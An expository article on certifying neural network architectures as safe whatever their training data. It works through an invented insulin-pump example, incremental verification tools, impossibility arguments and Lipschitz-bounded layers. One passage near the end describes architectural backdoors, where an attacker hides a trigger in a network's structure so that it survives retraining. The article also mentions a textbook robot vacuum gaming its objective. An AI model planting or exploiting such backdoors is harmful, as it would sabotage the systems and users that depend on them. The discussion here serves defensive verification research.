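# Certifying neural network architectures as safe for all training data

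## What it means to certify an architecture instead of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small steps, each of which multiplies some inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes on the sum. Designers fix the network's architecture: how many layers of steps it has, which steps feed into which, and what operations each layer performs. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. If $\theta$ is the list of weights, the architecture with those weights computes a function $f_\theta$. Retraining changes $\theta$, and so the function, but not the architecture.

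The makers of a network that controls something that can hurt people would like a proof that it meets a specification, a formal statement of what counts as safe behaviour. Such a proof usually covers one trained network with fixed weights, so it no longer applies if the network is trained further. Certifying an architecture means trying to prove once that every network in some class meets the specification, whatever data it was trained on. This kind of proof is a class-level certificate, and a network covered by one can keep learning without re-verification, a fresh check after every change of weights.

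An invented example makes this concrete. An insulin pump contains a small network that takes the wearer's blood glucose $g$, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and sets the rate of insulin delivery $f_\theta(g)$, in units an hour. The sensor reports values from 40 to 400. Every month the manufacturer retrains the network on the wearer's latest readings. The specification has three requirements, which must hold for all readings $g$ and $g'$ in the sensor's range (the numbers are for illustration and have no medical standing):

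- the rate stays between 0 and 5 units an hour: $0 \le f_\theta(g) \le 5$;
- the rate never rises when glucose falls: if $g' \le g$, then $f_\theta(g') \le f_\theta(g)$;
- the rate changes by at most 0.02 units an hour per mg/dL: $|f_\theta(g) - f_\theta(g')| \le 0.02\,|g - g'|$.

### What a check on a trained network proves

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) defines the ordinary verification problem. Given one network, a region of possible inputs and a property of the output, the task is to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or find an input for which it fails. The region normally contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one can't prove that the property holds for all of them. For the pump, the region is every glucose value from 40 to 400.

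Most verifiers that always reach an answer use branch and bound. The verifier first computes guaranteed bounds on the output, using a simplified outer approximation of the network. If even the worst-case bound satisfies the property, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, usually at a ReLU, a unit that computes $\max(0, z)$. One branch assumes $z \ge 0$, where the unit outputs $z$, and the other assumes $z < 0$, where it outputs 0, so neither branch needs to approximate that unit. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every branch or found a real counterexample. Each round of splitting can double the work. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method is fast in every case.

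Tool builders compare their progress at a yearly competition, where each test instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. Eleven teams entered in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers' report (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still calls neural network verification "an open problem". The competition's older specification language could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network. Two of the pump's requirements are of this kind, because they compare the rate at one reading with the rate at another. The report describes a new version of the language, released in 2026, that removes this restriction.

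A pump controlled by a single neuron, $f_\theta(g) = \max(0, wg + b)$, shows why changing the weights voids the result. Suppose training produces $w = 0.015$ and $b = -1.5$. The highest rate, at $g = 400$, is 4.5 units an hour, and the slope is never negative and never above 0.015, so all three requirements hold. Retraining on next month's data then raises $w$ to 0.018. The slope is still within its limit and the rate still falls when glucose falls, but at $g = 400$ the pump now delivers 5.7 units an hour, which is above the permitted rate. The first proof was correct, but it relied on $w = 0.015$ and doesn't cover the new weight. The same problem arises in every layer of a larger network, because each limit the verifier computes depends on the weights before it.

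### What "regardless of training data" can mean

Let $A(D)$ be the weights that the training algorithm $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, and let $f \models \Phi$ mean that the function $f$ meets the specification $\Phi$. A promise that a network is safe regardless of its training data can mean at least five different things.

- It can cover all weights: $\forall \theta:\ f_\theta \models \Phi$. Such an architecture is safe by construction, and it makes no difference how training works, or whether it works at all. The one-neuron pump doesn't qualify. Changing its formula to $\min(5, \max(0, wg + b))$ secures the first requirement for every possible $w$ and $b$, and neither of the other two.
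- It can cover all weights that a given training algorithm reaches from any dataset: $\forall D:\ f_{A(D)} \models \Phi$. Dangerous weights exist, but the algorithm never ends on them. If the pump's algorithm always finishes by setting a negative $w$ to zero, the second requirement holds in this sense. With a different algorithm the promise is void.
- It can cover all weights in a certified region $T$: $\forall \theta \in T:\ f_\theta \models \Phi$. With $b$ fixed at $-1.5$, every $w$ from 0 to 0.01625 meets all three of the pump's requirements. Any training method will do, so long as a final step returns stray weights to the region.
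- It can cover any network at all, provided that a runtime filter $F$ sits between the network and the pump: $\forall h:\ F \circ h \models \Phi$, where $h$ is an arbitrary function. The filter checks each proposed rate and replaces it if it is unsafe, and nobody needs to know what is inside $h$.
- It can cover all data distributions, with high probability: $\forall P:\ \Pr_{D \sim P^n}\big[f_{A(D)} \models \Phi\big] \ge 1 - \delta$. Here the dataset is $n$ independent draws from a distribution $P$, and $\delta$ is a small permitted chance of failure. Statistical learning theory deals in promises of this form, though its $\Phi$ is normally a limit on average error and seldom a rule for every single input.

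A proof for all weights gives the strongest guarantee, because it covers every training algorithm and every region of weights. A filter gives the same guarantee if it is counted as the architecture's last layer. A certified region of weights gives a guarantee about datasets if the training algorithm has to stay inside it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its definition of a safe update covers every new dataset, including one that an adversary picks, and it meets this definition by moving each update to the nearest point of a region already certified. The property in its experiments is average accuracy on an earlier task, which is much weaker than a ceiling on every dose. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the consequences of its own actions. The probabilistic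 guarantee can fail on an unlucky dataset, and it doesn't cover tampering with the data, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution.

None of this guarantees a useful network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that an update procedure that never changes the network satisfies their definition if the original network was acceptable. A pump that always delivers zero insulin meets all three requirements for all weights, but its wearer would soon need hospital treatment.

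### Where the question comes from

The idea of proving properties of systems that keep learning entered the AI safety literature as one of many research priorities. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) observed that ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour is fully known, whereas AI systems work in environments that their designers only partly know. This is a reason to build systems that learn, but learning makes verification harder. They wrote that the available theory offered probabilistic bounds, mostly for somewhat unrealistic settings, and that even there meaningful guarantees required prohibitively large samples.

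They also gave the general form of a verification theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A system with such a proof can still do harm if the assumptions φ are false or the requirements ψ are the wrong ones. Suppose the pump's sensor slips and reports 250 when the wearer's glucose is 70. A network that meets every requirement will still dose for 250. For a wrong requirement, the article repeats Russell and Norvig's textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible, and does so by emptying its bin onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. A class-level certificate has both weaknesses, and they may be worse, because without a monthly check nobody has a regular occasion to re-examine φ and ψ.

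The article treats self-modifying systems as a separate, longer-term problem. A system that rewrites itself and tries to prove its successor sound is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about systems as powerful as itself. Certifying an architecture avoids that difficulty because engineers, rather than the network, prove properties of a structure that training cannot alter.

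In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first version July 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry brought the question close to its present form. They describe a verifier as taking three inputs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and the property $\Phi$. Traditional verification assumes a fixed $S$, such as a program or a circuit, but a system that learns changes as data arrive. They argued that verification must therefore either account for these changes in advance or be repeated incrementally as they happen. They also called for "correct-by-construction" learning systems, in which engineers would design both the model's structure and its training so that the result has the desired properties.

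*The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) took up the point in one sentence, which describes accounting for future changes to the learner as "another underexplored challenge". The report is a catalogue of research topics from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. It also mentions proofs that stem from a system's architecture, but as a way of estimating how capable an advanced system could become.

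### Making the repeated check cheaper

Seshia and colleagues' less ambitious option, repeating the check incrementally, has since become its own research area. It avoids full re-evaluation after each update, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe as often impractical because it requires too much computation, takes too long, or needs training data that is no longer accessible.

Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that reuses the proof for an old network when verifying an updated one. The verifier's splits on the old network form a tree, with the original problem at the root and the solved pieces at the leaves. Each split refers to a ReLU in the architecture, so the same tree can be used for any network with that architecture. IVAN starts work on the updated network at the leaves of the old tree and skips the steps that led there. It also discards splits that helped little the first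 time and prioritizes those that helped a lot. In their small worked example, a fresh proof takes nine bounding computations, starting from the old leaves takes five, and trimming the tree as well reduces this to three.

Ugare and colleagues could calculate how far the weights can move before the old tree stops working in one special case, where only the last layer changes. The tree still works if the change is no larger than the old proof's margin divided by the size of the largest input to that layer (with a further factor for how the property weighs the outputs). On the one-neuron pump, the margin below the ceiling was 0.5 units an hour and the largest input was 400, so the limit was 0.00125. The month's retraining moved $w$ by 0.003, which exceeds that limit.

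IVAN's measured speedups are moderate. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh check on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks, which come from aircraft collision avoidance. In the best single case, the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73, a factor of 43. The main tests updated the networks by quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. For every image network, the coarser rounding gave the smaller speedup.

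*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, introduced a successor to IVAN called Olive in April 2025. Olive reuses the same tree but first visits the branches where a counterexample looks most likely. Across 1,445 problems it was mostly faster than IVAN, sometimes by a wide margin, but the advantage came from networks that violate the property. The two tools take about the same time when the property holds. This is disappointing for the pump's manufacturer, which can release an update only if the property holds for it.

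The same experiments show how similar the old and new networks have to be. Pruning sets a chosen share of the weights to zero, and on one CIFAR-10 network it led to these average speeds relative to a fresh check, where anything below 1 is a slowdown:

| Share of weights removed | IVAN | Olive (balanced variant) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 2.95 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 2.86 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 2.71 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
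| 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 7%, reusing the old proof was about fourteen times slower than starting over. The advantage of reuse also collapsed between 3% and 7% on a deeper CIFAR-10 network, but reuse still saved time at 12% on two smaller digit classifiers. Neither team's main experiments retrained a network on new data, so it's unclear what percentage would correspond to retraining on a month of new glucose readings.

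Research from 2026 changes little for networks that learn. Elsaleh and colleagues save the combinations of ReLU states that one search has ruled out and reuse them in a later search. This gives a speedup of up to 1.9 times, but their soundness proof requires both searches to concern the same network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, ranges of intermediate values that a verifier has already proved safe. A later query whose values fall inside a template needs no further work. The benefit varied widely between networks and training methods, and templates sometimes slowed verification down. The paper's own tool, which leaves templates out when they look unpromising, averaged 1.13 times the speed of the earlier template method.

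A twofold or threefold speedup helps, and it may well be enough for a small network updated monthly. The networks in the IVAN and Olive experiments have between 300 and about 9,500 neurons, and the time limits were on the order of minutes per problem. But a faster check can still find a counterexample, and the manufacturer then has to hold back the update, repair the network and try again. Nobody would be on hand to do that for a pump that learned continuously while someone was wearing it.

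## Which safety properties can hold for every training set

If a wearable pump's neural network keeps learning during use, its safety proof must also cover the weights it will learn later. No such proof exists for an ordinary network and an ordinary safety rule, because some setting of the weights breaks the rule.

### Why some weights break the rule

Most common architectures, if allowed to grow large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. This property is called universal approximation. For any such function $g$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, some network $f_\theta$ with that architecture satisfies $|f_\theta(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every input $x$ in the range.

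1. Suppose the specification $\Phi$ rules out some continuous function $g$ together with everything close to it. That is, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, every function within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ violates $\Phi$.
2. By universal approximation, some weights $\theta$ give a function $f_\theta$ within $\varepsilon$ of $g$.
3. So $f_\theta$ violates $\Phi$, and the claim $\forall \theta:\ f_\theta \models \Phi$ is false.

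All three of the pump's requirements rule out functions in this way. For the ceiling of 5 units an hour, let $g$ be the constant 6. Every function within 0.5 of $g$ stays above 5.5. For the rule that the rate never rises when glucose falls, let $g$ be a straight line from 4 units at a reading of 40 down to 1 unit at 400. Every function within 1 of $g$ is above 3 at 40 and below 2 at 400. For the slope limit, let $g$ climb by 2 units between readings of 100 and 110, where the limit allows a change of 0.2. Every function within 0.5 of $g$ climbs by more than 1 between those readings.

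The argument doesn't apply to a few specifications, such as "the rate at a reading of 100 is never exactly 2". An arbitrarily small change to the function can repair any violation of that rule, so step 1 fails. A safety engineer is unlikely to want such a rule.

The pump also has a fixed number of neurons, whereas universal approximation applies to families of networks that can grow. But a fixed architecture fails certification if it can represent even one bad function, and bad functions are often very simple. With $w = 0$ and $b = 6$, the one-neuron pump delivers 6 units an hour at every reading. If every rate in the training log is 6, perhaps because someone entered the wrong units, a training algorithm that fits its data well will settle on those weights. A certificate over all weights therefore requires a function class that excludes $g$ and all functions close to it.

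Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, starts from the same point but draws a much stronger conclusion, that every universal approximator useful for real tasks must fail catastrophically. That doesn't follow, because a class can contain dangerous functions without every useful member being dangerous. The neuron with $w = 0.015$ and $b = -1.5$ meets all three requirements, and it has the same architecture as the one stuck at 6. To support this conclusion, Yao argues that real tasks are themselves unstable and cites adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still change a network's answer. But if a person still sees the same object in the picture, the instability is in the network rather than the task.

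### Why undecidability is not the obstacle

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is a more common reason for pessimism. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "never outputs a forbidden command". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the property holds. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition. If a perfect verifier existed, an adversary could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, making the verdict wrong.

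Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always finds the truth about a program, but it doesn't determine what that truth is for any given program. The expressiveness argument shows that the claim of safety for all training data is false for a whole class of networks, so a better verifier would only confirm that it is false.

Undecidability doesn't arise for a single network of fixed size because, as Melo and colleagues point out, such a network performs a fixed number of operations and always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, someone could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs, but the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the reachability problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer, one output, and weights and biases limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

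Inputs that are real numbers of unlimited precision complicate verification. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, note that ReLU networks need only addition, multiplication and comparison, for which a decision procedure exists. Networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid also need the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding these networks' properties is equivalent to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which was still open when they wrote. Real hardware stores numbers in finitely many bits, so exhaustive search remains possible in principle.

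In practice, it is sometimes possible to prove that a particular network is exact. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, had a language model write the weights of small networks and then tried to prove the results exact. They checked a network for 8-bit arithmetic on all 327,680 inputs in 4.5 seconds. For a network that validates card numbers, they covered all $10^{16}$ sixteen-digit strings in a tenth of a second, because its running calculation can reach only 145 distinct states. A network that computes the day of the week got every date wrong by a day because one constant was 4 instead of 5. With that constant corrected, it was exact for every date from 1600 to 2399. Both versions had the same architecture, so the proof applies only to the corrected weights and not to the architecture in general.

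The question about all weights is also decidable, at least for ReLU networks and specifications made of polynomial inequalities. A violation exists if some weights and some inputs together satisfy a list of such inequalities, and questions of this kind belong to the existential theory of the reals. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves that a similar question, whether any weights bring the total training error below a threshold, is as hard as any question in that theory. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, adds that this training question may become undecidable for some smooth units. The pump example does not require the general procedure, because $w = 0$, $b = 6$ is a counterexample.

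Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) no algorithm can decide every question about all finite structures at once. The theorem rules out only a method that answers every such question. Individual questions about infinitely many systems can still have short proofs. For example, a final $\min(5, \cdot)$ keeps the pump within its ceiling however large the rest of the network is. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits, such as being contained or moral, are decidable.

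### Swapping the labels

Restricting which functions a network can represent can guarantee that it never outputs a dose above a set limit, whatever data it is trained on, but this does not ensure correct answers if the network learns from that data which answers are correct.

Suppose the pump has a second network that sounds an alarm when glucose is heading for a dangerous low. Its input $x$ is the trend in mg/dL a minute, and it computes the score $wx$. A positive score means alarm and a negative one means silence. The training data contain two examples: a trend of −2 with the label "alarm" ($y = +1$) and a trend of +2 with the label "silence" ($y = -1$). Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error. It starts from $w = 0$ and applies

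$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\, x_i .$$

The first step gives $w = -0.4$, and later steps approach −0.5. A new trend of −3 then scores 1.5, and the alarm correctly sounds.

If we swap the two labels and train again, every $y_i$ changes sign, so the first step gives $w = +0.4$. Whenever the two runs have opposite weights after one step, the formula gives them opposite weights after the next, so their weights stay opposite throughout training. The second network therefore approaches $w = +0.5$. At a trend of −3 it scores −1.5 and stays silent.

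The general statement is short. Let $\sigma$ swap the two labels, and let $\sigma D$ be the dataset $D$ with its labels swapped. A training algorithm $A$ treats the labels symmetrically if

$$f_{A(\sigma D)} = \sigma \circ f_{A(D)} .$$

At every input, one of the networks trained on $D$ and $\sigma D$ gives the right label and the other gives the wrong one. A guarantee over all datasets has to cover both datasets, so it can't include correct labelling, even at a single input. With $k$ classes, shifting the labels cyclically gives $k$ datasets, and only one of the resulting networks is right at any given input.

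Standard training methods have this symmetry. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) defines it for any number of classes and attributes it to gradient descent, with or without momentum, when the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) uses the same step-by-step induction for symmetries of the inputs. When the starting weights are random, the symmetry holds for the probabilities of outcomes, though two particular runs needn't mirror each other. The probability of a right answer after training on $D$ and the probability after training on $\sigma D$ add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2.

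Designers can break the symmetry by allowing only $w \le 0$ in the alarm network, so that it can never learn to sound the alarm for rising glucose. But training on swapped data then pushes $w$ to 0, and the alarm never sounds. The constraint uses what the designers knew before they saw any data to rule out one kind of wrong answer, without guaranteeing right answers.

This argument is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems, whose best-known form is in Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). They show that, by common measures of error, every learning algorithm does equally well on inputs outside the training data when results are averaged over all possible true labellings with equal weight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a small example. Three unseen inputs with two possible labels allow eight true labellings.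 Whatever an algorithm predicts, it makes no mistakes under one of the eight, one mistake under three, two mistakes under another three, and three mistakes under the last.

Wolpert's theorems vary the target function while holding the training data fixed, and relabelling does the reverse. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) comes closest to connecting the two approaches when it remarks that for every distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an "inverse" one on which it does badly.

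A guarantee that covers every training set fails if even one dataset violates it, however unlikely that dataset is. The usual objection to the no-free-lunch theorems, that real-world labellings are not all equally likely, therefore doesn't help establish such a guarantee. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the uniform average is a mathematical tool and not a description of the world, but adds that anyone who prefers one algorithm must still make an assumption about which problems occur.

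More data doesn't always help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a network cannot learn the role of an input that is never active in training. Suppose the pump has an "exercise" switch that reads 0 throughout the training log. Each correction to the switch's weight is a multiple of the switch's value, so every correction is 0. The first time the wearer presses the switch, the dose changes by an amount that no example has influenced.

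### What a certificate needs

These arguments leave room for a certificate that meets four requirements.

- The specification must not refer to anything that the network is supposed to learn. Engineers have to be able to write it down before they see any data.
- The class must be restricted, so that it leaves out every function that violates the specification.
- The proof must cover the whole class, including the arithmetic in which the networks run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network that computes distances through a maze in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, it gives wrong answers from step 684 on.
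- The update process must not be able to leave the class. A proof for neurons with $w \ge 0$ is worthless if one month's update can make $w$ negative.

A second theorem in Gumbau Mezquita's paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for self-modification in general, whether a system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the theorem assumes an update rule that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply to a rule that always returns a member of the safe class. For example, the pump with its output clipped at 5 can compute a different function every month and never exceed 5. Gumbau Mezquita describes containment measures such as shielding as each sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, and certifying an architecture does sacrifice generality.

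Even with a perfect update process, the certificate covers each version separately and doesn't compare one version with the next. For example, suppose the pump runs with $w = 0.010$ and $b = -1$, reads 200 mg/dL and delivers 1.0 unit an hour. It then updates to $w = 0.015$ and $b = -1.5$, reads 190 and delivers 1.35. Both versions meet all three requirements, but the rate has risen while the wearer's glucose has fallen, and it has changed by more than the slope limit would allow for a change of 10 mg/dL. The ceiling still holds across the update because it applies to one output at a time. Extending the other two requirements across updates takes an additional condition, such as a limit on how far one update can move the output.

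The table applies the four requirements to some things that a wearer or a doctor might want from the pump.

| Requirement | Can it hold for every training set? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays between 0 and 5 units an hour | Yes | It concerns only the output |
| The rate never rises when glucose falls | Yes, within one version of the network | It compares two outputs of the same function |
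| The rate changes by at most 0.02 units an hour per mg/dL | Yes, within one version of the network | It compares two outputs of the same function |
| The rate is 0 whenever the sensor reads below 70 | Yes | The designers know the threshold in advance |
| The alarm recognises every oncoming low | No | The meaning of the labels comes from the data |
| The dose suits this patient | No | Only data show how this patient responds to insulin |
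| The wearer's glucose never falls below 70 | Only with assumptions about the body | The network controls the dose, not the body's response |

"The dose suits this patient" cannot hold for every training set, for much the same reason that correct labelling cannot. Two wearers can have identical glucose readings, yet at a reading of 180 one may need 1 unit an hour and the other 3. If a clinic mixes up their records, each pump learns the other person's dose, and both pumps can still stay within every limit the designers set.

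The last row, about the wearer's glucose, describes the whole system instead of the network. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifications of this kind because nobody knows how to write a formula for "this picture contains a person", whereas "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state. Such specifications require assumptions about the environment, which they want the system to monitor while it runs. For the pump, the designers would have to assume a limit on how strongly insulin lowers glucose. If they base that limit on the most sensitive wearer they are willing to serve, the proof also covers everyone less sensitive, but those wearers may get smaller doses than they need.

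### Safety, liveness and the pump that does nothing

Most of the certifiable rows forbid something. Computer scientists call a requirement that nothing bad ever happens a safety property, such as "the rate never exceeds 5". A system violates one at a definite moment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "after a meal, glucose eventually returns to its normal range". No finite record can show a violation of a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later.

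Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If glucose must return to normal within four hours, a violation can be detected once four hours have passed. The architecture still can't guarantee that glucose will return to normal in time, because that depends on the wearer's body. It can guarantee an action, such as that the pump delivers at least 1 unit an hour whenever the sensor reads above 250. This lower limit on the output is as certifiable as the upper limit.

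Without such a floor, the pump that always delivers zero satisfies every property marked "yes" in the table, so some of these certificates can fairly be called trivial. Melo and colleagues describe a system that replaces every output it rejects with a fixed dummy output, and they accept that this may reduce accuracy. But a class of networks can include a useless member and still be useful, so a better test is whether it also contains good approximations to every safe function. If $S$ is the set of continuous functions that meet the specification, every network in the class should be in $S$, and the class should contain networks arbitrarily close to every function in $S$.

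For the ceiling and the floor at zero, this takes one line to check. Let $g$ be any safe dosing function, with values between 0 and 5, and let $h$ be an unrestricted network within $\varepsilon$ of it. Clipping $h$ to the range from 0 to 5 never moves it further from $g$:

$$|\mathrm{clip}(h(x)) - g(x)| \le |h(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon .$$

So clipping a universal approximator removes the unsafe functions without losing any safe ones. The clipped single neuron is just as safe but fails the test, because it can only produce one ramp between flat stretches at 0 and 5. No choice of $w$ and $b$ can give a wearer a steady 1 unit an hour between readings of 150 and 200 and more above that. Richer designs pass similar tests. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) proves a theorem of this form for outputs under linear constraints, *Learning Safety-Compatible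 Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) quotes one for a design called HardNet, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has one for functions that never decrease when an input increases.

Passing the test means that good weights exist, but training may not find them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that one set of weights makes their card-number network exact on every input. They also proved that, for checksums of this type, the gradient carries almost no information about which rule the network should learn. Results from carefully tuned gradient descent on the same architecture were consistent with this.

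### Flaws that retraining cannot remove

A specification can also be wrong, as the robot vacuum cleaner's was. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). It adds that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

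A class-level certificate also makes a wrong specification harder to correct. Requiring the pump to deliver at least 1 unit an hour at readings above 250 seemed a sensible way to rule out a pump that does nothing. But some wearers also inject insulin by hand when they see a high reading, and for them the extra unit could cause a dangerous low. An ordinary network might learn from a few bad nights to deliver less at high readings. A network with the floor built in can't learn this from any amount of data, because the designers have excluded the right function from the class. If the rule were only part of a monthly check, the manufacturer could drop it and release the better network. With the rule built in, the manufacturer has to change the architecture and prove the certificate again.

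An architecture can also guarantee a harmful property across training sets, which attackers can exploit. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. Attackers usually hide it in the weights, so retraining from scratch removes it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can hide one in the architecture instead. In one experiment, the researchers discarded all the weights of several compromised image classifiers and retrained them on a different dataset. This removed the backdoors in the weights but not the one in the architecture, whose trigger still reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

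Someone has to inspect the architecture itself, even if an honest party did all the training on clean data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that practitioners often copy architectures from public code, and that automated design tools produce networks with parts that people struggle to understand. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the attacks and defences that followed, found no mainstream benchmark that marks where the structural flaws are, so it is hard to tell whether a repair has removed a flaw completely.

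## Networks whose slope is bounded or has a fixed sign

Two of the pump's three requirements, the slope limit and the rule that the dose never rises when glucose falls, restrict how the dose responds to a change in glucose. Designers can build both into the layers of a network, so no training log can produce weights that violate them. Most research on the slope limit comes from image recognition, where it also limits how much a small change to an image can shift the network's output.

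### The Lipschitz constant

A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The double bars stand for Euclidean (straight-line) length. The pump's slope limit requires $f_\theta$ to be 0.02-Lipschitz.

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the factors multiply. If the first layer $f_1$ has constant $L_1$ and the second layer $f_2$ has constant $L_2$, then

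$$\|f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(f_1(x'))\| \le L_2\,\|f_1(x) - f_1(x')\| \le L_2 L_1\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Repeating this step shows that the constant of a network of any depth is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, the constant is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The bias $b$ cancels when we subtract one output from the other. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so its constant is 1.

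The product can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs the true constant is still 1 and the product has passed a million. Training an ordinary network and multiplying afterwards therefore tends to give a useless bound, which also changes with every update. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe the most common remedy, which is to give every layer a constant of 1 from the start. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, and multiplying the final output by 0.02 gives the pump its slope limit. (Bounded slopes also help to keep learned controllers stable.)

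### Keeping every layer at 1

Methods for bounding a network's slope differ in what they guarantee after retraining. Parseval networks, an early design from 2017, add a penalty to the training error when a weight matrix stretches or shrinks vectors. The penalty steers training towards matrices that preserve vectors' lengths, but a log full of strange readings may outweigh it, so the method gives no class-level certificate.

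Reparameterisation does give one. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix $\theta$, and the layer multiplies its input by $W = \Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed formula whose output always has spectral norm at most 1. The simplest such formula is spectral normalisation, $\Phi(\theta) = \theta / \|\theta\|$. Its drawback is that it scales down the whole matrix to control the one direction that the matrix stretches most. If a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and leaves another unchanged, normalisation leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the second to a quarter. Ten such layers shrink differences in the second direction about a millionfold, so later layers can hardly use them.

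Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve every length. One formula that always produces them is $\Phi(\theta) = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, where $\theta^\top$ is $\theta$ with its rows and columns exchanged and $\exp$ is the matrix exponential. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the result is a rotation whose angle depends on the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of $\theta$. Training can produce any angle, but no value of $\theta$ makes the layer stretch its input. Other designs use different formulas for the same purpose, or extend the idea to convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image.

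Some designers instead change the optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the weights, so that it moves each weight matrix from one orthogonal matrix to another. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this method in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters. The guarantee then depends on the training algorithm, so a manufacturer that switched to an ordinary optimiser would lose it. *LipNeXt* also computes most updates with a short approximation and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the data, so the Lipschitz constant can drift slightly in between.

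### Why ReLU falls short and sorting does not

A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers with ReLU activations can't approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though ideally it could. For example, it can't approximate the absolute value $|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1. An ordinary network computes $|x|$ as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. To keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, the first layer must send $x$ to $(x/\sqrt2,\ -x/\sqrt2)$, and the second must add the two results and divide by $\sqrt2$. The ReLUs between them set one of the two numbers to zero, so the output is only $|x|/2$.

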